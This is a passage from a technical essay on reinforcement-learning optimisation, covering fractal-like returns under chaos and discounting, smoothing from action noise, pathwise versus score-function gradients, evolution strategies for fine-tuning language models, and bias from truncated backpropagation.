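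These examples also show a limit to how much random starting states can help training. After a long enough chaotic rollout, the distribution over states is close to the long-run distribution regardless of the start, so averaging over starts does not remove any roughness in the long-run average.

### Discounting against divergence

For agents, the best-known result on this question is in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023), which considers an infinite rollout with a discount factor γ, a bounded set of states, and a deterministic policy and environment. Chaos magnifies a small change by a factor of e^λ per step, while discounting multiplies its effect on the return by γ per step. If λ exceeds −ln γ, chaos magnifies the change faster than discounting shrinks its effect.

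Their theorem concerns *Hölder continuity*. A return J is Hölder continuous with exponent α if, for parameter values θ′ close to θ,

|J(θ′) − J(θ)| ≤ C · |θ′ − θ|^α

for some constant C. With α = 1, the return is *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that its slope never exceeds C. A smaller α permits much sharper changes, including points where the slope is infinite. Wang and colleagues prove that for λ > −ln γ, the return is Hölder continuous with exponent

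α = −ln γ / λ.

The proof compares two rollouts that start a distance δ apart in a region of size 1. The distance between them grows to about 1 after roughly T* = ln(1/δ)/λ steps. Before then, their discounted rewards at step t differ by at most about δ·(γe^λ)^t. After T*, the size of the region keeps the states from moving further apart, so the difference is at most about γ^t.

If γe^λ is below 1, the differences shrink from the start and add up to a fixed multiple of δ, so the return is Lipschitz. If γe^λ is above 1, the differences grow until T* and then shrink, so the steps around T* dominate the sum, which is about γ^(T*) = δ^(−ln γ/λ).

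The argument so far covers a change in the starting state. A change in the policy's parameters slightly alters every action, and each altered action slightly changes the state from which the rollout continues. Each of these changes therefore has an effect with the same exponent as a change in the starting state, and discounting keeps the sum of these effects finite.

Suppose λ = 0.1, so a small difference doubles about every seven steps. With γ = 0.9, −ln γ is 0.105, just above λ, so the return is Lipschitz. Its slope can still be steep, because the discounted differences can total 187 times the original one. With γ = 0.99, −ln γ is only 0.01 and the Hölder exponent falls to 0.1. A change of 10⁻⁶ reaches full size after 138 steps, when rewards still carry 25 percent of their weight, so it may move the return by about a quarter of its scale. To halve that worst-case effect, the change would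 have to be about a thousand times smaller.

Wang and colleagues also plotted returns for simulated systems, computing each return from the first 1,000 steps of the rollout. A simple pendulum, which isn't chaotic, gave a nearly straight line over a very small range of parameters. The acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, gave curves that became rougher as γ increased. A hopping robot's curve was almost straight at γ = 0.8 and jagged at γ = 0.99.

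They estimated the exponent by adding random noise to the parameters and measuring how the variance of the return changed with the size of the noise. If the return is smooth, halving the noise cuts the variance to a quarter. For the acrobot at γ = 0.9, the variance fell more slowly, and they estimated the exponent to be 0.43.

### How much the theorem proves

The theorem guarantees a minimum level of smoothness, but the actual return may be much smoother. Wang and colleagues note that if every state earns the same reward, the return is constant however chaotic the system is. Later papers often state the result too strongly. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the objective as "a fractal" whenever λ exceeds −ln γ, but nobody has proved that.

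To show that the exponent can't be improved in general, Wang and colleagues use an example without any chaos. The state is a number between −1 and 1, and each step multiplies it by θ, which is greater than 1, and clips the result to that range. The cost is the state's distance from zero. An agent that starts exactly at zero stays there, while one that starts nearby drifts to an end of the range and stays there. As a function of the starting state, the total cost therefore has a cusp at zero, with exactly the exponent in the theorem. However, a single cusp isn't a fractal, and for an agent that starts at zero, the cost doesn't depend on θ at all. In a variant where the policy can also push the agent away from zero, the cusp does appear in a policy parameter.

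The theorem also applies only to an infinite horizon. Wang and colleagues state that the return is differentiable if the horizon is finite and every step is differentiable. Their plots of 1,000-step sums therefore show a steep and jagged return, but no such plot could show that the derivative does not exist.

I don't think a finite horizon helps much, though. With λ = 0.1, a slope can grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, over 1,000 steps. A derivative that holds only over a distance of 10⁻⁴³ is no use for training that changes parameters by a millionth at a time. Training depends on whether the return has a steady trend over the distance of one update.

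### Noise in the actions

The theorem is about deterministic policies, but agents trained with score-function gradients usually have random ones, often drawing each action from a Gaussian centered on the policy's mean action. This randomness makes a large difference to whether the expected return is smooth.

Suppose that two policies have preferred actions that differ by at most d at every step, and that both add Gaussian noise of width σ. A standard result in probability theory, Pinsker's inequality, limits how much their distributions over whole rollouts can differ. The expected returns of the two policies can then differ by at most

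d·√T / (2σ)

times the gap between the best and worst possible return. The Lyapunov exponent doesn't appear in this bound. For σ = 0.05, T = 1,000 and d = 10⁻⁶, the expected return moves by at most 0.03 percent of the gap, even if the same change would completely alter a rollout whose random draws were held fixed. Chaos still scrambles each rollout, but noise had already spread the rollouts over many possible futures, and a tiny change in the policy barely alters the probability of each.

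Wang and colleagues' 2023 paper includes an example of a random policy whose expected return has a cusp. The example is consistent with the bound because the noise shrinks to zero at the cusp.

*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* gives another condition for smoothness, which the bound above doesn't need. If a change in the current state moves the probability distribution of the next state by less than 1/γ times that change, the distribution of returns varies smoothly, and so does its average. The paper suggests that everyday noise usually makes this condition hold, which seems too optimistic. When the same noise is added to every next state, a change in the current state moves the distribution exactly as far as it would move the next state without noise, so the condition is no easier to meet.

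Smoothness alone doesn't make a gradient cheap to estimate, since the estimates can still vary a great deal from one rollout to another.

### The cost of smoothing

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse how noise changes the shape of the objective. They treat the return from a given state as a function of the next action. When that action is drawn from a Gaussian, the expected return is a smoothed, or "mollified", version of this function.

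The heat equation describes the same blurring. If the original function is the temperature along a metal rod, the blurred one is the temperature after a time equal to σ². Heat evens out small variations first. A ripple of frequency k, such as cos(kx), keeps its shape and shrinks by the factor

exp(−k²σ²/2).

The paper gives this factor without the ½, but the formula above follows from its heat equation. A ripple with a wavelength equal to σ shrinks to about three billionths of its height, while one ten times as long keeps 82 percent (67 percent without the ½). Noise therefore removes the fine jaggedness that chaos produces and leaves the broad trend in place.

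The formula is exact for one noisy action if the rest of the rollout stays the same. When the policy adds noise to every action, changing σ also changes the later rewards and the states the agent visits, so the heat equation is only a guide to the whole objective. The equation fits evolution strategies better, because they add noise to the parameters, and the function this noise blurs doesn't depend on σ.

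Blurring removes useless ripples, but it can also remove a narrow peak that is the best solution. The objective stays jagged if there is too little noise, and good solutions disappear if there is too much. Wang and colleagues connect this to the uncertainty principle, under which a blurring function cannot be both narrow enough to preserve the original objective and smooth enough to remove all its high frequencies.

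One test of the trade-off used a simulated one-legged hopper that had to learn to stand. Training succeeded with noise of σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, and failed with σ = 0.005 and σ = 5. The two successful values differ by a factor of ten, so at least on this task the noise level didn't need fine-tuning.

A quadrotor simulated in two dimensions did worse. It has two propellers and flips over unless they push almost equally. The system isn't chaotic, but the return has a narrow spike at the best policy. Wang and colleagues computed this policy with a classical method from control theory, then started training from it with noise of σ = 0.1. Performance collapsed after one round of updates and never recovered. They conclude that the noise had smoothed out the spike.

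This is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Wang and colleagues rescaled every gradient to the same length, so each update moved the parameters by a fixed distance, even at the optimum. On a narrow enough spike, this alone could cause a fall. Repeating the run with smaller steps or less noise would show which cause matters more.

Removing the noise at the end of training brings the original problem back. Engineers often want the finished robot to have a deterministic controller, whose return lies on the unblurred landscape. The blurred objective contains almost no information about that landscape's fine detail. Recovering a ripple of wavelength σ would require multiplying every measurement, including its error, by about 370 million. Training with noise can therefore find policies that work well across a neighbourhood of actions, but it can't reliably find one that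 works only when every action is exact.

### Learning on rough landscapes

*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025) describes the objectives of many robot tasks as fractal but reports that a basic score-function method learns these tasks well. This suggests that rough landscapes are not a severe obstacle in practice, since the simplest methods should suffer most from them. The basic method did much worse than PPO, a popular refinement that discourages large changes to the policy, until its critic, the network that predicts returns, received at least 50 updates for every update of the policy. It then roughly matched PPO on three simulated robots and beat it on the other two, the four-legged Ant and a humanoid.

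The study uses the Hölder bound to explain why the critic needs so many updates. If a small change in the policy can change the return sharply, the critic's predictions quickly go out of date. On this account, roughness means that training requires more updates, but doesn't prevent it. The study didn't measure how rough the landscape was along the training path, so the robots' policies may have spent much of training in smooth regions.

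There is some evidence that training leads to regions where the return is smooth. The return was jagged around the hopper's initial policy but smooth after successful training with σ = 0.05, because a robot that stands steadily damps small disturbances. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* reports a similar effect in the logistic map and another simple chaotic map, which became less chaotic as agents got better at holding them near an unstable fixed point.

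In the same paper's other two tasks, a weak swimmer had to reach a goal in a swirling current. The swimmer couldn't calm the water, so the chaos remained throughout training. PPO still learned all four tasks, in about a fifth of the time two other methods took. The paper attributes this to the smoothing effect of PPO's random actions, but it didn't test this by varying the amount of noise.

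## Two ways to estimate the gradient, and how each fares under chaos

Training can follow the slope of a smooth expected return, but it has to estimate that slope from a limited number of rollouts. The pathwise and score-function methods both provide estimates, and chaos affects their errors very differently.

### Two formulas for one slope

A rollout of a single step is enough to derive both methods. Suppose that the policy has one parameter θ and takes the action a = θ + σε, where ε is a random draw from a standard Gaussian and σ sets the amount of noise. If the action earns the return f(a), the expected return is

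J(θ) = average of f(θ + σε) over all draws ε.

The pathwise method holds each draw fixed and works out how the return changes with θ. Differentiating inside the average gives

dJ/dθ = average of f′(θ + σε).

The score-function method holds the actions fixed and works out how their probabilities change. Raising θ makes actions above θ more likely and actions below it less likely. For a Gaussian, the log-probability of an action changes at the rate (a − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Statisticians call this rate the *score*. Weighting each return by its score gives

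dJ/dθ = average of f(θ + σε) · ε/σ.

The two formulas agree for any smooth f that doesn't grow too fast, because integration by parts turns one into the other. But the errors of their individual samples can differ greatly. With f(a) = a², θ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the true slope is 2. A pathwise sample is typically off by 0.2 and a score-function sample by 10.7. Subtracting a baseline from the return (here, the return of the noise-free action) reduces the score-function error to 2.9 without changing the average estimate. The score-function method still needs about 200 times as many samples for the same accuracy, so engineers have good reason to prefer pathwise gradients on short, smooth problems.

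In a rollout of T steps, the pathwise method again holds the draws fixed and differentiates the whole return. This gives the sum of Jacobian products described in the section on exploding gradients, and under chaos the sum's typical size grows as e^(λT).

The score-function method starts from the probability of the whole rollout. This is a product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum in which only the policy's terms contain θ. If g(t) is the gradient of log π(action | state) at step t, this gives the formula from the first section:

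gradient of J = average of return × (g(1) + g(2) + … + g(T)).

This formula contains no Jacobian of the environment, so the Lyapunov exponent doesn't enter it. It does contain the return, but the return stays within its range however fast nearby rollouts separate.

### Linear growth instead of exponential

Suppose the return never exceeds R in absolute value, and let F be the average squared length of one step's score g(t). The squared length of the estimate is then at most R² times the squared length of g(1) + … + g(T). Expanding the squared length of this sum gives T terms |g(t)|² and the cross terms g(i)·g(j) with i ≠ j.

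The cross terms average to zero. The probabilities of all possible actions at a step add up to 1 whatever θ is, so a change in θ that raises some of them must lower others by the same total. This makes the average of g(j) zero, given everything that happened before step j. The earlier score g(i) is already known by then, so its product with g(j) also averages to zero. Only the T squared terms remain:

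average of |estimate|² ≤ R² · T · F.

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for Gaussian action noise, where F is at most B²n/σ². Here n is the number of components in an action, and B limits how strongly the parameters move the policy's preferred action. With n = 1, B = 1, σ = 0.1 and a return between 0 and 1, 100,000 rollouts are enough to reduce the typical error to 1 at a horizon of 1,000 steps, and 200,000 are enough at 2,000 steps. For the same accuracy, the pathwise gradient of the logistic map needed about 10¹⁸ rollouts at 30 steps and would need about 10³⁶ at 60.

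If the return is a sum of T rewards, R can grow in proportion to T, in which case the bound grows as T³. This is much faster than linear growth but far slower than exponential growth.

This result weakens premise 3, that every alternative to the full pathwise gradient drops distant effects, changes the objective or requires too much compute. The score-function gradient keeps distant effects, and it leaves the objective unchanged if the policy is already stochastic. The remaining objection is that it can still require a prohibitive amount of compute.

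One reason is that F can become very large when the policy has little randomness. Reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies both F and the number of rollouts needed by 100. A policy that picks from a list of actions has a similar problem. If it picks some action once in a thousand times, it takes about a thousand choices to see what that action does, and many times more to measure its effect against the noise.

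Even when the noise is bounded, the signal may be too small to detect. Suppose chaos scrambles the state so that an action's effect on the expected return halves every ten steps. After 200 steps, the effect is about a millionth of its original size. The number of rollouts needed to detect it grows with the inverse square of its size, so it rises by a factor of about 10¹². Chaos can therefore make the score-function gradient impractical to estimate too, by shrinking the signal. This matters less than it might seem, because an action with almost no effect on the expected return is hardly worth learning about. It matters more if a less noisy policy could have controlled the chaos and given the action a larger effect.

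### Where the balance tips

Evolution strategies apply the score-function formula to random perturbations σε of all d parameters, so each rollout's estimate is its return times ε/σ. The average squared length of this estimate is at most R²d/σ². This bound does not contain λ or T, but it grows with the number of parameters, so when rollouts are short and well-behaved, the pathwise gradient takes far less compute.

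A calculation with invented numbers illustrates when that changes. Suppose that chaos adds a ripple of fixed height and frequency ω to the return. The ripple's slope is proportional to ω, so it contributes squared noise proportional to ω² to the pathwise estimate. It contributes squared noise proportional to d/σ² to the evolution-strategies estimate, with the same constant. Evolution strategies are therefore less noisy once

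ωσ > √d.

If ω grows as e^(λT), with λ = 0.1, d = 100 and ωσ = 0.01 at the start, the two methods need equally many samples when e^(0.1T) reaches 1,000, near step 69. At step 40, evolution strategies need about 335 times as many samples as the pathwise gradient. At step 100, the pathwise gradient needs about 485 times as many as evolution strategies, and at step 200 about 200 billion times as many.

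The number of parameters, d, has little effect on the crossover. Raising d from 100 to a billion moves it only to about step 150, because exponential growth soon makes up for any fixed factor. But even where evolution strategies are the less noisy method, they are impractical with a billion parameters, because the bound R²d/σ² is enormous at any horizon.

Metz and colleagues plotted a similar comparison for one parameter, using a shallow bowl plus a sine wave. As they raised the wave's frequency, the variance of the pathwise gradient grew, while the variance of the evolution strategies estimate stayed constant. They also report that PPO, which uses score-function gradients, easily outperformed all their attempts to train the four-legged Ant with pathwise gradients.

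### The cart-pole and the unicycle

Parmas and colleagues compared the estimators while trying to make a method called PILCO more flexible. PILCO learns a probabilistic model of a robot from a few real trials, then improves the policy by predicting what would happen in further trials. It approximates the distribution of predicted states as a Gaussian at every step. Sampling individual rollouts instead would allow almost any kind of model, but a researcher who had earlier tried this with pathwise gradients had failed and blamed local minima.

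Parmas and colleagues found that variance was the main cause. They used the cart-pole task, in which a cart moves back and forth to swing a pole upright and then balance it. They moved the policy's parameters along a line and estimated the gradient at each point from 1,000 rollouts of only 30 steps each. The pathwise gradient was accurate at first, but further along the line its variance was about 4 × 10⁵ times larger, so an accurate estimate there would have required about 4 × 10⁸ rollouts.

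The score-function estimate stayed accurate along the whole line. It also agreed with the slope that Parmas and colleagues got by comparing average returns at clearly different parameter values. The agreement is good evidence that the expected return was smooth even where the pathwise gradient was useless.

Their score-function gradient used the score of each predicted state instead of the usual score of each action, because the policy was deterministic and the randomness came from the model's predictions. It differentiates through one step of the model at a time, so no long product of Jacobians builds up.

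They also combined the two estimators in an algorithm called *total propagation*, which works backwards from the end of the rollout. At each step it computes a pathwise and a score-function estimate, averages them with weights inversely proportional to their variances across rollouts, and passes the result to the step before. The algorithm can therefore use pathwise derivatives over short stretches, where they are precise, and rely on the score function where those derivatives start to explode. Even at parameter values where the full pathwise gradient had more than a million times the variance of the alternatives, using pathwise derivatives over short stretches reduced the variance by 10 to 50 percent for batches of up to 250 rollouts.

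Parmas and colleagues then trained policies with each method, repeating every experiment 100 times. The table gives the share of successful runs. The noise column gives the noise variance relative to a standard setting.

| Task | Noise | Pathwise | Score-function | Total propagation | PILCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Cart-pole | 1 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
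| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Cart-pole | 9 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Cart-pole | 16 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Unicycle | Low | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The score-function gradient did much better than the pathwise gradient on the cart-pole at standard noise and above. With little noise, the pathwise gradient did better. The difference was clearest on the unicycle, a balancing task with 20-step rollouts, where the pathwise gradient succeeded in 80 percent of runs and the score-function gradient in 47 percent. The bound implies this reversal, since F grows as the randomness shrinks. Parmas and colleagues give the same explanation, that when rollouts stay close together, their returns differ too little to reveal a gradient. When they multiplied the variance of the model's noise by 100 in the low-noise cart-pole task, the success rate of total propagation rose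 from 82 to 96 percent.

The pathwise gradient also did surprisingly well on the standard cart-pole, with a 74 percent success rate. Its variance explodes only in parts of the parameter space, and many training runs evidently got past those regions. Reusing the same random draws at every update reduced the success rate to 23 percent. With fixed draws, the pathwise gradient is the exact gradient of the average over those draws, so training follows the exact slope of a jagged curve rather than a noisy estimate of the slope of a smooth one.

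There were obstacles besides variance. In a version of the cart-pole task whose cost function let the pole swing up from either side, total propagation succeeded in 48 percent of runs at standard noise, compared with 73 percent for PILCO. Parmas and colleagues suggest that PILCO's Gaussian approximation helped by forcing all the predicted rollouts to one side.

### Jumps and stiff contacts

Suh and colleagues confirmed the effect of chaos in simulations of a double pendulum, where the variance of the pathwise gradient overtook that of the score-function gradient as the horizon grew. They also showed that pathwise gradients can fail without chaos.

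The simplest case is a return that jumps from 0 to 1 when the action passes a threshold. As with the ball at the top edge of the wall, the derivatives of single rollouts don't capture the jump. The pathwise estimate is therefore always zero, so its variance is also zero and can't be used to detect the error. The score-function estimate remains correct on average.

Many simulators replace such jumps with steep ramps, which makes the pathwise gradient correct on average but not necessarily in practice. If the ramp is a thousandth as wide as the noise, only about one sample in 2,500 lands on it. A batch of 100 samples has a 96 percent chance of missing it and giving a gradient of exactly zero. Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias*, and it is a problem for total propagation and similar methods, which give more weight to the estimate that seems less noisy.

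Stiffness, meaning that forces change steeply with position, mainly increases the variance. In one of their tasks, a block had to push another block to a target within 200 steps, and a simulated spring supplied the contact force. Pathwise gradients trained the policy faster than score-function gradients when the spring was soft, but more slowly when it was 100 times stiffer. In a simplified game of tennis, also 200 steps long, the policy trained with pathwise gradients missed many balls, while score-function training succeeded.

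Suh and colleagues proposed a blend of the two gradients that also uses inverse-variance weights but limits the pathwise gradient's weight when that gradient differs too much from the score-function gradient. The blend avoided the failures at jumps and learned slightly faster than the score-function method in the tennis and friction tasks.

These experiments leave open whether undetected jumps or plain variance is the bigger problem on realistic robots. In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) first repeated the earlier experiments and confirmed that empirical bias exists and misleads inverse-variance weighting in tasks built around jumps. They also found that the safeguard of Suh and colleagues needs retuning for every task, with settings ranging from 0.005 to 100 million.

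Their own safeguard compares the spread of the returns with the spread of the pathwise gradients. If the returns vary a lot while the gradients hardly vary, the samples have probably missed a jump, and the program uses only the score-function gradient. One setting worked for all the tasks, even with small batches. In the stiff pushing task, however, neither safeguard moved the weights far from plain inverse-variance weighting, which suggests that the stiff spring caused variance and not bias.

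They then trained three simulated robots (a cart-pole, the Ant and a hopper) after making the ground contacts 10 times stiffer for the Ant and 50 times stiffer for the hopper. Here they used inverse-variance weighting with a separate weight for each time step and action component, and did not try to detect jumps.

- On the cart-pole, every method did about equally well except the pure score-function gradient, which lagged behind.
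- On the Ant, the stepwise weighting earned the highest returns. Both pure gradients struggled.
- On the hopper, the score-function gradient beat the pathwise gradient, and the stepwise weighting again did best. An earlier method that builds pathwise gradients into PPO failed to learn.

Even when tuned, Suh and colleagues' safeguard did no better on the Ant than ordinary inverse-variance weighting. Onoda and colleagues conclude that for these robots, controlling variance matters more than detecting discontinuities.

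The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on three simulated robots, and Onoda and colleagues didn't run their own jump detector on them. Parmas also developed the inverse-variance weighting that the study defends. The result doesn't establish that chaos caused the variance, because stiff contacts can produce large gradients in a single step. But it shows that a training program can keep using pathwise derivatives on robots where those derivatives fail alone, if it measures their reliability at each step.

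### Evolution strategies for language models

Salimans and colleagues brought evolution strategies to deep learning in 2017. Their policies for simulated robots and video games performed about as well as policies trained with the usual reward-based methods, although training needed more data. For years afterward, researchers used the method only on networks with up to a few million parameters, because the factor of d in its variance seemed to rule out anything larger. Yom's estimate of 10¹⁸ measurements for a billion parameters is based on the same factor.

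Qiu, Gan and colleagues (*Evolution Strategies at Scale*, 2025) nevertheless used it to fine-tune all the parameters of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each update used only 30 perturbed copies of the model. Each copy always picked its most probable next token, so all the randomness came from perturbing the parameters. The main task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3.

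Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models, compared with 17.9 points for PPO and up to 21.4 for GRPO. GRPO, a score-function method common in language-model training, samples several answers to the same question and uses their average score as the baseline. Evolution strategies usually reached the same accuracy as the other two methods with less than a fifth as many training examples.

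Qiu and colleagues argue that noise in the parameters suits long rollouts because a single draw determines the whole rollout, while a score-function method draws new noise at every token. This matches the bounds above, which depend on the horizon T for noise in the actions but not for noise in the parameters.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, disputed the comparison. They tested two small models on four mathematics and reasoning tasks, and GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by 3 or 4 points. Both groups tested the same two models on Countdown, with these accuracies in percent:

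| Model | Method | Qiu and colleagues | Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Evolution strategies | 37.3 | 53.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 14.8 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Evolution strategies | 16.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | 14.5 | 37.6 |

GRPO's results differ much more between the two groups than evolution strategies' results do. Much of the large advantage that Qiu and colleagues found for evolution strategies therefore probably comes from a weak GRPO baseline, even though they tuned GRPO for each model.

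A third comparison, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026), trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks. After 300 updates, evolution strategies were ahead on all four by 1.5 to 5.2 points. The three studies suggest that the methods are roughly equal on such tasks, which is remarkable given that evolution strategies estimate the gradient in billions of dimensions from 30 measurements.

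Hoy and colleagues offer an explanation. An update that averages N random perturbations consists mostly of random movement in directions that have nothing to do with the task. If this movement is a pure random walk, then after U updates of step size α the parameters should have moved a distance of about

α · √(d·U/N).

With their settings (α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion, N = 30), this predicts a distance of 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.28 and 173.00, while GRPO moved the parameters by only 1.00 and 1.84. Almost all of the movement under evolution strategies was therefore random drift. Training still works because most directions barely affect the model's answers on the task. In the few directions that do affect them, the small updates keep pointing the same way and add up.

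Yom's estimate may well be right for an accurate gradient, but training doesn't need one. Training without an accurate gradient has only been shown to work for models that already have most of the relevant abilities, where a small change in a few directions has a large effect.

The drift harms some of the model's other abilities. After training on all four tasks in turn, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen by 3.7 points with evolution strategies and risen by 0.8 with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, it had risen by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fallen by 1.3 with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, dropped by about 10 percent from its best value during Countdown training. It kept falling after progress on Countdown had stopped, as one would expect from a random walk. They used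 30 perturbations per update and note that using more would reduce the randomness.

### Larger populations, and what the noise smooths

Larger populations used to be impractical because every perturbed copy needed its own set of billions of parameters. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) builds each perturbation from two thin matrices, so the copies can share most of their computation. The method, EGGROLL, trains billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster than standard evolution strategies at large population sizes. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) calculates that these perturbations add only 0.098 percent to the sampling variance in a matrix 4,096 entries wide, assuming the objective is locally close to linear.

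With the same hardware and training time, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35 percent on Countdown when trained with EGGROLL and 23 percent with GRPO. EGGROLL also raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 13 to 30 percent, with answers of up to 5,000 tokens.

Training from scratch took much more compute. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, with populations of up to 1,048,576. It slightly outperformed a conventional network trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per update, but the largest run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. A population of two did far worse. So the factor of d does increase the compute needed when a model is trained from scratch.

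It is less clear whether evolution strategies help language models by smoothing a jagged objective. Qiu and colleagues propose this explanation for their results but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for it. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the smoothing becomes negligible, and the average update approaches the ordinary gradient, if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of parameters d grows. But their theorem assumes that this gradient changes gradually near the current parameters, and that assumption fails in a chaotic rollout.

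Hoy and colleagues used σ = 0.0015. By the blurring formula from the previous section, this would erase ripples with a wavelength of 0.0015, measured in the direction they vary, but mostly preserve ripples ten times as long. Measuring how the score of a long rollout varies over such distances would show whether smoothing matters for these models. Countdown and competition mathematics are a limited test because each rollout is a single written answer, with no environment responding as the model writes.

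## Truncated backpropagation and the bias it brings

Score-function gradients and evolution strategies avoid long products of Jacobians because they do not differentiate through the environment. Truncated backpropagation keeps the derivatives but multiplies fewer Jacobians together. It also saves memory and allows many parameter updates per rollout. Engineers used it on recurrent networks for these reasons long before anyone applied it to robots.

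### What truncation deletes

Truncation at K steps keeps only the first K terms of the sum of Jacobian products from the section on exploding gradients:

B(t) + J(t) B(t−1) + … + J(t) … J(t−K+2) B(t−K+1).

Truncated backpropagation deletes every gradient term with K or more Jacobians. The rollout doesn't change, since the state is still passed forward across the cut and every reward still counts towards the return. But the gradient includes only the effect of the last K actions before each reward on that reward.

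In practice, most programs divide the rollout into consecutive segments of K steps and stop the derivatives at the borders. The derivatives of a reward then reach back only to the start of its segment, which is between one and K steps, or about half of K on average.

Truncation is especially damaging if the only reward comes at the end. In a 1,000-step rollout with K = 10, the gradient omits the effect of the first 990 actions on that reward.

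### A gradient with the wrong sign

Suppose a drone can make a burst of speed with strength θ. Each unit of θ earns 1 point immediately but overheats a motor, which loses 10 points 50 steps later. The true derivative of the return with respect to θ is 1 − 10 = −9. With backpropagation truncated to K = 10 steps, the derivative is +1, because it omits the later penalty even though every rollout's return includes it. Training therefore makes the burst stronger, and the return falls by 9 points for each unit added to θ.

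Averaging over more rollouts reduces *variance* but not *truncation bias*. Suppose that the full gradient has a typical error of 100 per rollout and the truncated gradient an error of 1. A single full gradient has the right sign only slightly more than half the time, but an average over 10,000 rollouts gives −9 with an error of 1. The same average of truncated gradients gives +1 with an error of 0.01, which still has the wrong sign.

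Discounting can produce the same behaviour for a different reason. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 points counts for only 0.05 after 50 steps, so the derivative is +0.95. This gradient is correct for the discounted objective, under which the burst is worthwhile. Raising γ above about 0.955 makes the derivative negative. A truncated gradient with several parameters, however, generally isn't the gradient of any objective, so the usual guarantee that training settles at a local optimum doesn't apply.

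Truncation is also easy to confuse with vanishing gradients, where the distant terms are already small. If every step shrinks a disturbance by a factor of 0.9 and all the direct effects are equal, the terms beyond 50 steps make up only 0.5 percent of the gradient, and deleting them does little harm. *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* (2019) bounds the bias by assuming that gradients decay rapidly beyond the network's memory. In a chaotic rollout the deleted terms are the largest, but they are mostly noise, so deleting them can still help.

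### Influence balancing

Truncation bias doesn't require chaos. *Unbiased Online Recurrent Optimization* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2017) demonstrates this with a small task called influence balancing, in which a parameter has a positive effect in the short term and a larger negative effect later. The paper compares the task to choosing the daily dose of a drug whose effects change after various delays.

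The main version has 23 units in a row. At each step, every unit keeps half of its value and adds half of its right-hand neighbour's. The 10 units on the left also receive +θ, and the 13 on the right receive −θ. The goal is to bring the leftmost unit to 1.

In the long run, each unit's input contributes twice its size to the leftmost value, so the true derivative is 2 × (10 − 13) = −6. But the positive contributions arrive first. The derivative computed by looking back 10 steps is +10, and it turns negative only after about 40 steps. With segments, many positions can look back fewer than 40 steps, and the average derivative over a segment of L steps is roughly 658/L − 6 once L is large. This average is still positive at 100 steps and becomes negative only above about 110.

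The experiments fit this calculation. Training with 10-step and 100-step segments diverged, while 200-step segments worked, even though a signal takes only 22 steps to cross the row. In a rerun by Vicol and colleagues, 100 steps were enough. A smaller learning rate doesn't help, because it only slows the movement in the wrong direction.

The Jacobian is constant and all its eigenvalues are ½, so the Lyapunov exponent is −ln 2. Full backpropagation would work on such a stable system, so the failure comes entirely from truncation.

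### Evidence from larger systems

Chaos and truncation bias both caused failures on the four-legged Ant robot. Metz and colleagues stopped the derivatives at regular intervals in a 400-step rollout and varied the interval. With short intervals, the robot usually learned to lunge a short distance to the right and stay on its feet. Long intervals always failed, and only a narrow range in between produced a robot that walked.

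One would expect truncation bias to produce the lunge, since lunging earns reward immediately and only later keeps the robot from going further. The failures at long intervals fit the exploding gradients that the same study measured on the Ant. But the sweep covers only one task, so the location of the band is weak evidence about other robots.

*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) provides the most thorough evidence for learned optimizers. Wu, Ren and colleagues tuned learning rates to minimize the loss after a limited number of training steps. Shortening the objective this way, as discounting does, differs from truncating the gradient, but it ignores the same later effects. They computed the gradients exactly and optimized thoroughly, so poor results had to come from the short horizon.

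The first experiment used a simple loss that curves steeply in some directions and gently in others, with noise in every gradient. In the steep directions, the parameters soon reach the bottom and jitter around it. Lowering the learning rate reduces the jitter at once but stops progress in the gentle directions, where most of the long-term improvement lies. A schedule chosen to minimize the loss one step ahead therefore lowered the learning rate much too early. After 250 steps, its loss was 63.86, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed settings and 4.25 for a schedule optimized over all 250 steps.

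Removing the noise eliminated the bias. The analysis also shows that the bias disappears when all directions have the same curvature and noise. Short horizons can therefore be harmless, but ordinary neural network training has both noise and very uneven curvature.

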